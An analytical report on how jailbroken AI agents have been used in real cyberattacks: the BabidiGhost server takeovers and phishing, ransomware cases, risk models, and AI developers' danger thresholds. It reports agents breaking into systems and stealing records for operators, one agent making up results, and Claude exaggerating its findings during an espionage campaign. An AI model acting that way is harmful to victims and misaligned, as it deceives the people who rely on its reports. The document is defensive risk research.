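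Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* describes one of the orders concerning the exit stage, in which the operator had the agent sort customer records with bank account numbers into 13 files of 1,000 each, presumably for a buyer or for fraud. The title is misleading, since the thefts in the article were from the insurer and the towns. According to ThreatRoundup, the agent found 49 addresses belonging to banks but could not reach any of them, because they accepted connections only from approved locations. A cryptocurrency exchange also withstood more than 180 of the agent's attack programs.

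SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026), published a week after the first report, analyzes a second server, where the agent had been running. The operation was much larger than SOCRadar had first thought.

| | First report, November 20 | Second report, November 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Nine days in November | October 16 to November 25 |
| Targets | More than 50 | 19,979 servers running one type of software |
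| Successes | 2 breaches among 14 targets studied | 1,093 servers taken over |
| Last known activity by the operator | November 14 | November 25 |

The operator was still giving orders 11 days after the model's provider cut off the agent's access on November 14, the date the first report gave for the end of the operation. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* adds that the agent had made up results at least once, so SOCRadar counted only the successes that other evidence supported.

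The second server also held evidence of attempts to make money. Thousands of people in Belgium received a fake €52 fine from a site posing as the tax authority's, and the operator captured at least seven payment cards. If all seven came from the 7,647 fake fines that reached their targets, that is about one card for every 1,100 emails. The cards may not have been charged, but seven payments of €52 would have brought in €364, compared with the agent's recorded model bill of about $27. That bill excludes the cost of at least 15 servers the operator was running.

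SOCRadar believes he wanted to resell the data and commit fraud. Neither of ThreatRoundup's accounts mentions a completed sale or any money reaching him.

### Payments in India, and gangs that held back

The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) relays a warning from CERT-In, India's national agency for responding to cyberattacks. The attackers moved money by exploiting trusted business processes at financial and technology firms to trigger unauthorized payments. These attacks came closer to completed theft than any in the other reports, though a bank can sometimes reverse an unauthorized payment before the thief withdraws the money. "AI-assisted" is a loose term that could cover anything from a better-written email to an agent that ran the attack.

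BushidoToken, who tracks ransomware every day, reports in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (2026) that newer and smaller groups are trying out autonomous attack tools, while the people who carry out attacks for leading gangs such as Akira and Qilin are "conspicuously absent". If agents could already run entire ransomware schemes reliably, one would expect the most successful gangs to be using them. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026) likewise concludes that criminals, despite expectations, have not taken to fully autonomous hacking and mostly use AI to speed up routine work.

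Some established groups do use AI for that kind of help. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to people working with two ransomware gangs. The servers held AI chats, stolen logins and 46 versions of the program that locks victims' files.

The leading gangs may have little use for an agent that breaks into networks because they already have people who can. Or they may be using agents and hiding it better than the newcomers do. BushidoToken mentions one small group that ran its attack tool from the same server as its website. A more careful gang would be much harder to catch using agents.

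### How far the reports can be trusted

A company like Anthropic can see what an attacker asked its model to do, but not what later happened in the attacker's bank account or cryptocurrency wallet. Sysdig saw the attack but not the attacker's instructions. Investigators who find an exposed server may see both, plus the stolen data, but usually no record of what a buyer paid. None of these investigators was well placed to observe payments, so the absence of payments from their reports is only weak evidence that the attackers earned nothing. Banks and police could often find out more, but they learn of the attack later, if at all.

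The way investigators find these operators also biases the evidence. BabidiGhost, the users of exploit_agent and the ransomware affiliates were all discovered because somebody had left a server open. Like crime scripts based on court files, the known cases overrepresent people who are bad at covering their tracks, and who may also be bad at cashing out. This makes criminals who use AI look less competent than they are, possibly by a lot.

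Unreported failures have the opposite effect. Researchers write about the break-ins they find, but an agent that tries 50 companies and fails each time may leave nothing that anyone would report. In the reports that do include failures, most attempts failed. BabidiGhost's agent took over 5.5% of the servers it targeted, and the hacker whom Fagerland discovered got into about 8% of the stores. At $4 a target, though, an attacker can accept a success rate of 8%. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two serious flaws in October, hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited them appeared within days. Otto reports that most of the programs did not work and that AI had probably written them.

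The companies that publish these reports also have something to gain. Sysdig and SOCRadar sell security services, and Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) combines its warning with an advertisement for the company's AI defense product. A criminal's use of Claude embarrasses Anthropic, but its reports also present Claude as powerful and the company as vigilant.

Commercial interest seems to have affected the labels in these reports more than the details, so the specific findings deserve a good deal more trust than the titles. Between August 2025 and November 2026, people at Anthropic, Sysdig and Google each described an attack as end-to-end, and the last two also called theirs a first. These claims can all be true only because "end-to-end" meant different things: a data theft with ransom demands, a ransomware attack with no usable key, and a break-in. But Clark himself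 disclosed the missing key, the unexplained login and the doubtful bitcoin address, all of which weaken his headline, and SOCRadar corrected its first account within a week.

An agent's own account of its work deserves less trust. Claude exaggerated its findings during the espionage campaign, BabidiGhost's agent made up results, and JadePuffer's code mentions a backup that nobody has found. An investigator who reconstructs an attack from such records could credit the AI with stages it never completed. The operator could make the same mistake, which is one reason people still had work to do in most of these cases. Estimating how much that work limits the danger requires risk models.

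The table gives the division of work in each case, with "not reported" where there is no public information.

| Case | Preparation | Execution | Exit | Money obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | AI looked for vulnerable systems; a person directed it | AI broke in and took data | AI set ransom amounts and wrote the notes; collection not reported | Demands of $75,000 to $500,000; payment not reported |
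| Espionage, 2025 | People chose targets; AI looked for weaknesses | AI broke in; people approved key steps | AI sorted the data; people decided what to take | None sought |
| JadePuffer | AI searched the first server; source of the database login not reported | AI encrypted and deleted data | AI left a note; key apparently lost, owner of the wallet unknown | Not reported |
| exploit_agent | People set up the system; AI found flaws | AI broke in; who took the data not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
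| 600,000 card records | Not reported | AI agents helped one operator attack and steal records | Not reported | Not reported |
| $5,000 campaign | A person deployed the agents; who chose the stores not reported | AI broke in | Not reported | Not reported |
| BabidiGhost | A person gave orders; AI wrote programs and searched for weaknesses | AI broke in and took data, under frequent orders | AI sorted records on request; sale not reported | At least seven cards captured; income not reported |

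## Risk models and why partial competence matters

In most of the recorded attacks, a person still did part of the work. The agents had partial competence, meaning they could do some stages of a scheme but not all. Risk models are one way to estimate how much harm this could cause. They divide an attack into steps, assign a number to each, and combine the numbers. Researchers at Google DeepMind started from what each step costs an attacker, while SaferAI, a French nonprofit, started from the chance that each step succeeds.

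### What each phase costs an attacker

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. For example, attackers asked for help researching known software flaws or making fraudulent business emails more persuasive. Part of the evidence comes from government-backed hackers' use of Google's Gemini, so it may be a poor guide to ordinary criminals. It also shows what attackers wanted from AI rather than what they achieved with it.

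From these records and files on past breaches, the researchers chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malicious software and attacks through previously unknown flaws. To find bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated how much work and money a colleague of average skill would need to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. These included the WannaCry ransomware attack and the theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax. Each attack had seven phases, and a phase counted as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

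| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious software) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation (making use of a flaw) | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery (getting the software to the target) | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control (directing it remotely) | 6.4% | 3 |
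| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | 3.2% | 2 |

These shares limit how much AI can save in each phase. If AI did all the weaponization for free, the average attack would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for about 56% more attacks. If it did all the installation for free, the budget would pay for only about 3% more. Cutting the cost of weaponization by a tenth would save more than eliminating the cost of installation.

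But an expensive phase doesn't necessarily limit how many attacks succeed. An attacker who has written malicious software can reuse it, so they may pay that cost only once. The experts also estimated costs for some of the most ambitious attacks on record, several of them by governments, whereas an ordinary ransomware gang can rent its software. And the phases end when the attacker has stolen or destroyed something, so, as in the UK institute's fraud study, none of them covers getting paid.

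To test the bottleneck skills, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished hacking challenges from Pattern Labs, the company now called Irregular. In early 2025, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them. Its success rate was highest (40%) on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and lowest (6.25%) on exploiting flaws. In Irregular's later tests, which used different challenges, GPT-6 Astra was instead much better at exploiting flaws than at evasion.

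Rodriguez and colleagues want to track AI's effect on attackers the way economists track inflation, by repricing a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve. This would capture savings that a pass-or-fail test misses, since a cheaper step can help an attacker even if the AI can't complete the attack. Gemini solved 30% of the malware challenges, but that doesn't mean it makes malware 30% cheaper. The researchers published solve rates and a heat map of potential savings, but not a new price for each attack.

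### A ransomware gang's year in numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models for SaferAI, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading government. Each multiplies four factors:

yearly harm = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances that its steps succeed. The modelers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated the chance that each would work given that the one before it had. This allows for some dependence between steps.

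Their published example concerns gangs of about ten people who break into companies with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million, steal data, lock the files and demand a ransom. It starts from a world without useful AI, in which ten such gangs make 200 attempts each. The researchers arrived at ten gangs by making rough assumptions about the roughly 700 ransomware groups. They assumed that 200 are of this kind, 80 of those attack companies of this size, 32 of those both steal and lock data, and about ten of those get in through flaws in internet-facing systems. They consider anything from one gang to 40 plausible.

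Nine steps have an uncertain outcome. The least reliable are running malicious code on the victim's machines (50%) and breaking in (60%), and none of the others is below 65%. Multiplying the nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance of technical success. A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 to recover from, plus an average of $165,000 in ransom, because 30% of victims pay about $550,000 each. The total is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

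On these figures, each gang carries out about 13 technically successful attacks a year and gets paid for about four of them. Only 2% of attempts end in a payment, and victims lose almost five times what the gangs receive. Unlike the cyber ranges, the model includes the victim's decision to pay, though it has no separate step for laundering the money.

### From benchmark scores to dollars of harm

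The model uses two benchmarks to account for AI capability. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. Experts look at the hardest task an AI can solve and estimate what each factor would be if attackers had that AI. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), did this for a single step of an attack.

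Nine human experts made these estimates for the small-company ransomware model, in two rounds with a discussion between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five experts, made a second set of estimates for that model and the only estimates for the other eight risk models. The table uses the simulated experts' most likely values. The success rates and harm in the last two columns are calculated by multiplying those values in the same way as the baseline, with the four steps that nobody re-estimated left unchanged.

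| | No useful AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of technical success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Harm per year | $102 million | About $250 million | About $560 million |

The AI of October 2025 raises no step's chance of success by more than about 11 percentage points, but together these small improvements raise the overall success rate by more than half. An AI that makes several steps slightly easier can therefore add a lot of harm even if it can't complete an attack itself.

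The chance that the victim pays hardly changes. The simulated experts reasoned that it depends on the victim's finances, backups and insurance, regardless of the attacker's skill. The human experts disagreed widely on this step and had little relevant evidence to use. The indicator for ransom negotiation is the score on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and Murray and colleagues concede that neither benchmark is a good fit.

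A program fits a probability curve to each expert's range so that the simulated totals reflect the experts' uncertainty. In each of 100,000 runs, it draws a value for every factor from the same expert's curves and multiplies the values together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the procedure. For the AI of October 2025, 90% of the simulated totals fall between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range.

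The most common simulated total, about $103 million, is not comparable to the baseline figure, because it is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, while the baseline is a set of best guesses multiplied together. The two figures are almost equal, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference. The human experts expected far larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

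Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their model's exact numbers. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not react. The model is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Two people who disagree about the danger can check whether they differ on the number of gangs, the chance of breaking in or the chance of payment, then look for evidence on that factor.

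### Why a high score may not mean a high risk

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that an AI's success at a task measures only part of the risk it poses. The risk also depends on whether attackers would adopt the AI, which is more likely if it saves them money or lets them attack more targets, and on how much harm they would then cause.

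Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 technical questions an attacker might ask. The models answered at least 90% of the questions, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. They still rated the risk as moderate, because an assistant like this speeds up familiar techniques but doesn't enable a complete novice to carry out an attack, or an experienced attacker to run hundreds at once. Their judgment is reasonable for the models of 2024, though they did not measure how much time an attacker would save.

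They also discuss phishing, where AI had seemed certain to help. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the FBI's complaint center saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023. An industry group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom's free web address service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. They mention Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, testing how convincing an AI's emails are would measure the wrong skill.

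But the counts are weak evidence because they don't show whether each email became more effective. Attackers may also have been slow to adopt the new tools, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge. They also accept that a change in circumstances could suddenly make a neglected capability useful, which is a reason to keep testing broadly. They said one worrying development would be openly available software that automated a ransomware attacker's work after the break-in. By July 2026, Sysdig had recorded an agent doing much of that work, although it apparently lost the key.

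### Ways to supply a missing stage

The simplest way for an operator to make up for an agent's weaknesses is to do the parts it can't. BabidiGhost did this by giving his agent constant orders. If an agent cuts the human work on an attack from five days to one, the same gang has time for five times as many attacks, even though the agent completes none of them by itself.

The simulated experts in SaferAI's study expected a much smaller increase. They estimated that the AI of October 2025 raised the number of attempts by only about 7%, because more attacks bring a greater risk of detection and are harder to organize. The human experts disagreed about how far these limits would apply. Partial competence helps a gang a lot if working time is what holds it back, but much less if the gang is already making as many attacks as it is willing to risk.

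An attacker can also buy the missing stage. In the ransomware business, an "operator" supplies the malicious software, typically for about 20% of the ransom, and may also negotiate with victims and launder the money. Someone who can only break into networks can therefore take part. This is also why SaferAI, in its example, puts the gang's chance of obtaining its tools at 100%, even though weaponization is the largest cost in Google's survey.

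Anyone buying a stage of a scheme still needs a willing seller. The human experts noted that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is being accepted, and that the LockBit group had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. An agent can't gain a criminal reputation through hacking skill alone.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) suggests that an agent with a payment method and a freelance platform account could hire people for physical tasks it can't do, and that these people might not know they were helping with a crime. The paper is a legal scholar's argument about who would be responsible, rather than evidence that agents can run such a crime. Krook's main example is RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people. Its listings include taking photographs, attending meetings and, in one case, delivering a drink.

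The example shows that an agent can advertise a task, but not that strangers would reliably carry out one stage of a crime, keep quiet about it and hand over the proceeds. Some users call the site a scam. Still, many money mules believed they had taken an ordinary job, so it is plausible that people could unknowingly carry out the last stage of a scheme. Recruiting them would be another stage for the agent to get right.

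An agent can make it worthwhile to attack more often even if it fills no gap. Suppose each attempt costs $300 and one in a hundred works. Each success then costs $30,000 on average, so the attacker needs victims who will yield more than that. If AI reduces the cost of an attempt to $10, a success costs $1,000, and many smaller victims become profitable. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an estimate by the research group METR that AI does some tasks for a thirtieth of what human labor costs. Their phishing example also supports this argument to some extent. If the loss of free web addresses really caused the drop in 2023, a small increase in the cost of each attack was enough to prevent many of them.

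### Who gains most from the same agent

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an offender's resources to a ladder that has to reach a gate, the point where a particular harm becomes feasible. A government or an established gang starts with much of the ladder built, while a novice has only a few rungs. AI adds the same rungs to everyone's ladder, but only some people then reach the gate.

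A hypothetical example illustrates the size of the difference. Suppose AI raises the chance of breaking into a company from 10% to 60%. A gang with an 80% chance of completing the rest of the scheme would go from 8 completed schemes per hundred attempts to 48. A novice with a 5% chance of completing the rest would go from 0.5 to 3. Both would complete six times as many schemes, but it would take 16 novices, each making as many attempts as the gang, to add as many completed schemes as the gang does.

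A gang that could already break in 60% of the time would gain nothing. The most worrying offenders are therefore those who lack only the skills the agent has, such as an experienced fraud group that has money launderers but no hackers. Testers can't identify these offenders from a single score for the agent. Musheno recommends stating whose abilities a test is meant to represent, what the model adds, and which obstacles remain.

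### When easing a stage changes little

All these arguments depend on the agent easing a stage that was limiting what someone could do. Automating a stage can be difficult, expensive and impressive even if that stage doesn't limit how much of the crime occurs. Thieves with too few money mules gained nothing from more stolen passwords, and a gang that already has more break-ins than it can exploit gains nothing from another hundred.

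SaferAI's example offers some support for this view. Murray and colleagues' figures imply that each attempt takes about five days of one person's work. That work costs about $600 at the $30,000 a year they assume for a Russian cyber professional, while the average attempt brings in more than $10,000 in ransom. If wages were the only limit, gangs would already be making far more attempts. Something else must be limiting them, perhaps the difficulty of finding people they can trust or the fear of arrest. An agent could reduce the number of trusted people a gang needs, but extra attacks would also attract more police attention.

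Biology provides some of the best evidence that help with one step may not carry over to the whole. According to CSIS, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people with only the internet. But in a separate trial in which 153 people did laboratory work, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed several stages. The trial used models from mid-2025 and can't rule out a modest effect. Laboratory work also involves physical skills that hacking doesn't. Even so, a test of the written protocol alone would have made AI look much more useful than the trial did.

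The two sides in effect assume different kinds of scheme. SaferAI's formula multiplies the stages, which suits a crime like spam but not one like account theft, where a shortage of money mules may have set the limit. The formula can account for such a shortage only if the experts remember to lower their estimates of the number of attempts or the chance of payment. Most real crimes probably fall between these two kinds, and the stage that sets the limit can change once AI makes another stage easier.

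### Finding the bottleneck in a given crime

Prices and unused stock would help to show which step limits a particular crime. Suppose agents make break-ins much more common. If a shortage of break-ins was limiting ransomware, the number of ransoms paid should rise at a similar rate. If the limit is at a later step, stolen logins should pile up unsold and become cheaper, while money launderers should be able to charge more. Researchers can't distinguish between these cases by counting attacks alone, so they also need to count payments over the same period.

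Sudden disruptions can also help show which stages are bottlenecks. When banks closed spammers' merchant accounts, researchers could see which sellers recovered and how quickly. They could make the same comparison when police arrest a group of launderers or an AI company cuts off a gang's access. If the gang's income barely changes, the gang had other ways to do that stage. BabidiGhost carried on after his agent's provider cut him off, which suggests that access to any one provider was not his bottleneck.

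Experiments could isolate the effect of AI more directly. Researchers could give some participants AI help with every stage of a simulated scheme, others help with only one stage, and others none, and count how many in each group finish. They would need both novices and experienced people, because the stage that stops each group may differ. Such a study would be expensive, and the payment stage would be as hard to reproduce as it is in tests on volunteers.

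The answer may also differ for profit and for harm. In SaferAI's ransomware example, about 80% of the damage is the cost of recovery, which victims bear whether or not they pay. If agents doubled the number of successful attacks but the number of payments stayed the same, the gangs would earn no more, while the damage would rise by about 80%. Difficulty in getting paid would protect victims only if the gangs eventually stopped attacking because of it.

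## Developers' danger thresholds, for whole schemes or single skills

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how capable a model must be before the company treats it as dangerous and adds protections. This threshold can depend on whether the model completes an attack, how much it helps a person, or how much cheaper it makes the attack. The choice determines how much of a scheme testers must see the model carry out before the company adds protections.

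### What OpenAI means by High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. For hacking, a model can reach each rating in either of two ways.

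| Rating | By a whole operation | By a skill |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations |
| Critical | Invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal | Without human help, finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them |

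The general test for High is whether the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Both routes are examples of this, so a model could arguably qualify by removing some other bottleneck.

OpenAI uses the phrase "end-to-end" for the whole-operation routes but doesn't define where an operation starts or ends. Neither threshold mentions collecting a ransom, selling data or getting away. OpenAI also uses the phrase for much smaller achievements, such as an "end-to-end exploit" against an operating system in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That exploit is a chain that starts with a flaw and ends with greater control of one machine.

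OpenAI's framework comes closest to describing a whole scheme under "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. That ability includes deceiving people where the attack requires it. But OpenAI lists it as a research category, an area it's still studying, and sets no High or Critical threshold for it.

### The evidence behind the Critical rating

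OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026. It still rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High that summer, explaining in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model could find flaws and build pieces of attacks but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

On August 7, OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, and it confirmed the rating on September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the rating to the model's ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating is therefore based on a skill rather than on carrying out a whole scheme, and most of the published evidence concerns that skill.

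The strongest evidence comes from two long laboratory tests on real software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. In one test, Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts later found that this version lacked some normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the other test, it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain greater control within 12 hours.

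Astra also got a perfect score on a benchmark of 41 known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that some of them were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one, and used that instead. OpenAI built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

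There is less evidence for the whole-operation route. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine of ten at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, with an average of 27%. Irregular also tested the models on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest.

The threshold requires success against "many hardened" systems, but Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A browser and an operating system are important targets, and Irregular's successful attacks also included phones and cloud databases. The rating is reasonable if "hardened" means well protected by ordinary commercial standards, but harder to defend if it means the best protection available. OpenAI says such decisions involve judgment about all the evidence, so no particular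 score determines them.

OpenAI considers whole operations more explicitly when it designs safeguards. It uses three catastrophic scenarios: an attack program that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions. For each, it asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker would need. Risk models use the same questions to assess partial competence, but the definition of Critical does not include them.

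GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol received the same rating in November, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) two weeks before the UK institute published its results on Zero Energy. Those results are the best public evidence that either Astra model can carry out a long attack on a hardened network.

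### Thresholds based on uplift or cost

Other developers have defined their danger thresholds differently. The comparisons here use their 2025 wordings, which may no longer apply at the end of 2026.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, started with catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the threat scenarios that could cause them. One outcome was the automated, end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network. Another was widespread economic damage from long-running, large-scale fraud and scams, which OpenAI's thresholds do not cover. Meta would rate a model Critical and stop development if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the threat scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. It would rate a model High and not release it if the model gave significant uplift but did not enable the whole scenario.

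The "uniquely enable" test requires a comparison with what attackers could do without the model. OpenAI says Meta's framework influenced its own criteria, which include a similar test called "net new". An outcome is net new if the same type of attacker could not achieve it at the same scale and cost with, for example, the tools of 2021. One romance scam is not net new, but a single person running ten thousand at once might be. OpenAI uses this test to decide which areas to track, whereas Meta used its version to decide whether a particular model had crossed a danger threshold.

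A test of uniqueness can also become harder to meet as rival models improve, depending on what the company counts as already available. OpenAI has a separate rule for rivals' models. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

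Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reached one threshold if it helped enough with high-impact cyberattacks to reduce their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. In September 2025, the company replaced this with a test of whether the model's help would cause additional harm on a severe scale. Neither version required the model to complete an attack by itself.

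A tenfold cost reduction is a more demanding threshold than it may sound. For an attack to become ten times cheaper because AI does part of it for free, that part must have accounted for at least 90% of the cost. In Google researchers' survey of past attacks, the most expensive phase averaged 36%. AI would have to do the five most expensive of the seven phases for free before the average attack became ten times cheaper.

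The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no formal threshold for hacking, though the company said it would continue to assess the risk. The policy's first threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was uplift to people with a basic technical background, while its first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate a junior researcher's work.

### What the EU's code requires

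The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to develop scenarios for serious risks, including hacking and harmful manipulation, and to set measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. Their evaluations should draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could. Each company words its own tiers, so the code does not require a threshold based on completing a scheme.

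OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the code and a California law, shows how much freedom this allows. It has three tiers for hacking, and the upper two closely follow High and Critical. The middle tier adds that the model gives substantial uplift to small organizations, so it combines help for people with automation. Its examples include long, stealthy campaigns and consistent operations that avoid discovery, neither of which is in the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of High.

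This document also sets a lower bar for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A fraud that takes $2,000 each from a million people causes $2 billion in losses, but it is unclear whether it would count as a single incident.

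OpenAI classes extortion and theft by an AI acting autonomously as loss of control. Its tiers for that risk measure general autonomy and the ability to evade monitoring, not whether a model could complete either crime. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation, and its examples of that risk concern influence operations and elections rather than scams.

### One network attack, several answers

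GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of Zero Energy is a useful test of these wordings because it is a complete network attack with no ransom or escape.

| Threshold | Would the result meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, whole operation | Probably | The model took over a network built to be secure, though nobody was defending it |
| OpenAI High, skill | Probably | It found and used a route that nobody had planted |
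| OpenAI Critical, whole operation | Arguably | It had only a broad goal and did original research, but started with too much access |
| OpenAI Critical, skill | Not by itself | One simulated network is not many real systems |
| OpenAI Long-range Autonomy | No threshold to meet | The network also had no employees to deceive |
| Meta 2025, corporate network | Unclear | The scenario is similar, but nobody tested whether attackers needed the model |
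| Meta 2025, large-scale fraud | No | There were no victims to deceive |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Unclear | There is no estimate of what the attack would cost without AI |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No threshold to meet | The policy had no formal threshold for hacking |

OpenAI's ratings don't depend on whether an attack earns a ransom. A model that took over a network and then threw away the decryption key, as JadePuffer apparently did, could count as completing the operation even though its operator would have no key to sell. This is defensible for a threshold about severe harm, because an attack on a hospital or power company can be disastrous whether or not anyone gets paid.

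OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, though the model never completed Zero Energy. In practice, a model can be rated High without completing an attack this difficult.

### Acting early or waiting for a complete attack

People can agree on when a model has crossed a threshold set at completing a whole scheme. A company has to justify delaying a product or stopping a training run, and "it took over the network in every completed run" is more convincing than a high score on a set of puzzles. Puzzle scores also become uninformative once every new model does well. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag tasks and another benchmark it used to assess the High threshold, because models had reached the top of both. OpenAI also acknowledges in the governance framework that some tests can rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has it.

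The main objection is that such thresholds trigger too late. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for hacking vague and warns that AI could "massively boost humans" before it automates attacks. In BabidiGhost's campaign, for example, the agent needed constant orders, but together he and the agent took over more than a thousand servers. An agent like his would not have met a threshold that strictly required end-to-end completion.

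The commentary also partly answers its own objection. If a company provides a model only through its own service, small-scale misuse will probably come first, and the company can notice it and withdraw access. Anthropic noticed the extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025. But this safeguard doesn't work for models that anyone can download, and BabidiGhost continued after his provider cut him off.

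OpenAI's wording avoids some of the delay because a model can reach either rating through skill alone. The company has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools once it decided on August 7 that the model might be Critical, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating.

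An earlier trigger would do little about ordinary fraud, because OpenAI counts only very large harms as severe. Even the most capable AI in SaferAI's ransomware example raised yearly damage to about $560 million, well under 1% of the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI counts as severe. An agent could run a profitable scam from first message to cash withdrawal without reaching any of the *Preparedness Framework*'s thresholds, if it lacked dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI handles such misuse through its ordinary safety training and usage rules, and reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when asked to commit fraud as an agent.

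Two thresholds are a reasonable compromise if the first leaves enough time to prepare for the second. For hacking, OpenAI had about six months between its first High model and its warning that Astra might be Critical. In April 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it was still promising a revision, and in September it rated Astra using the 2025 definition.
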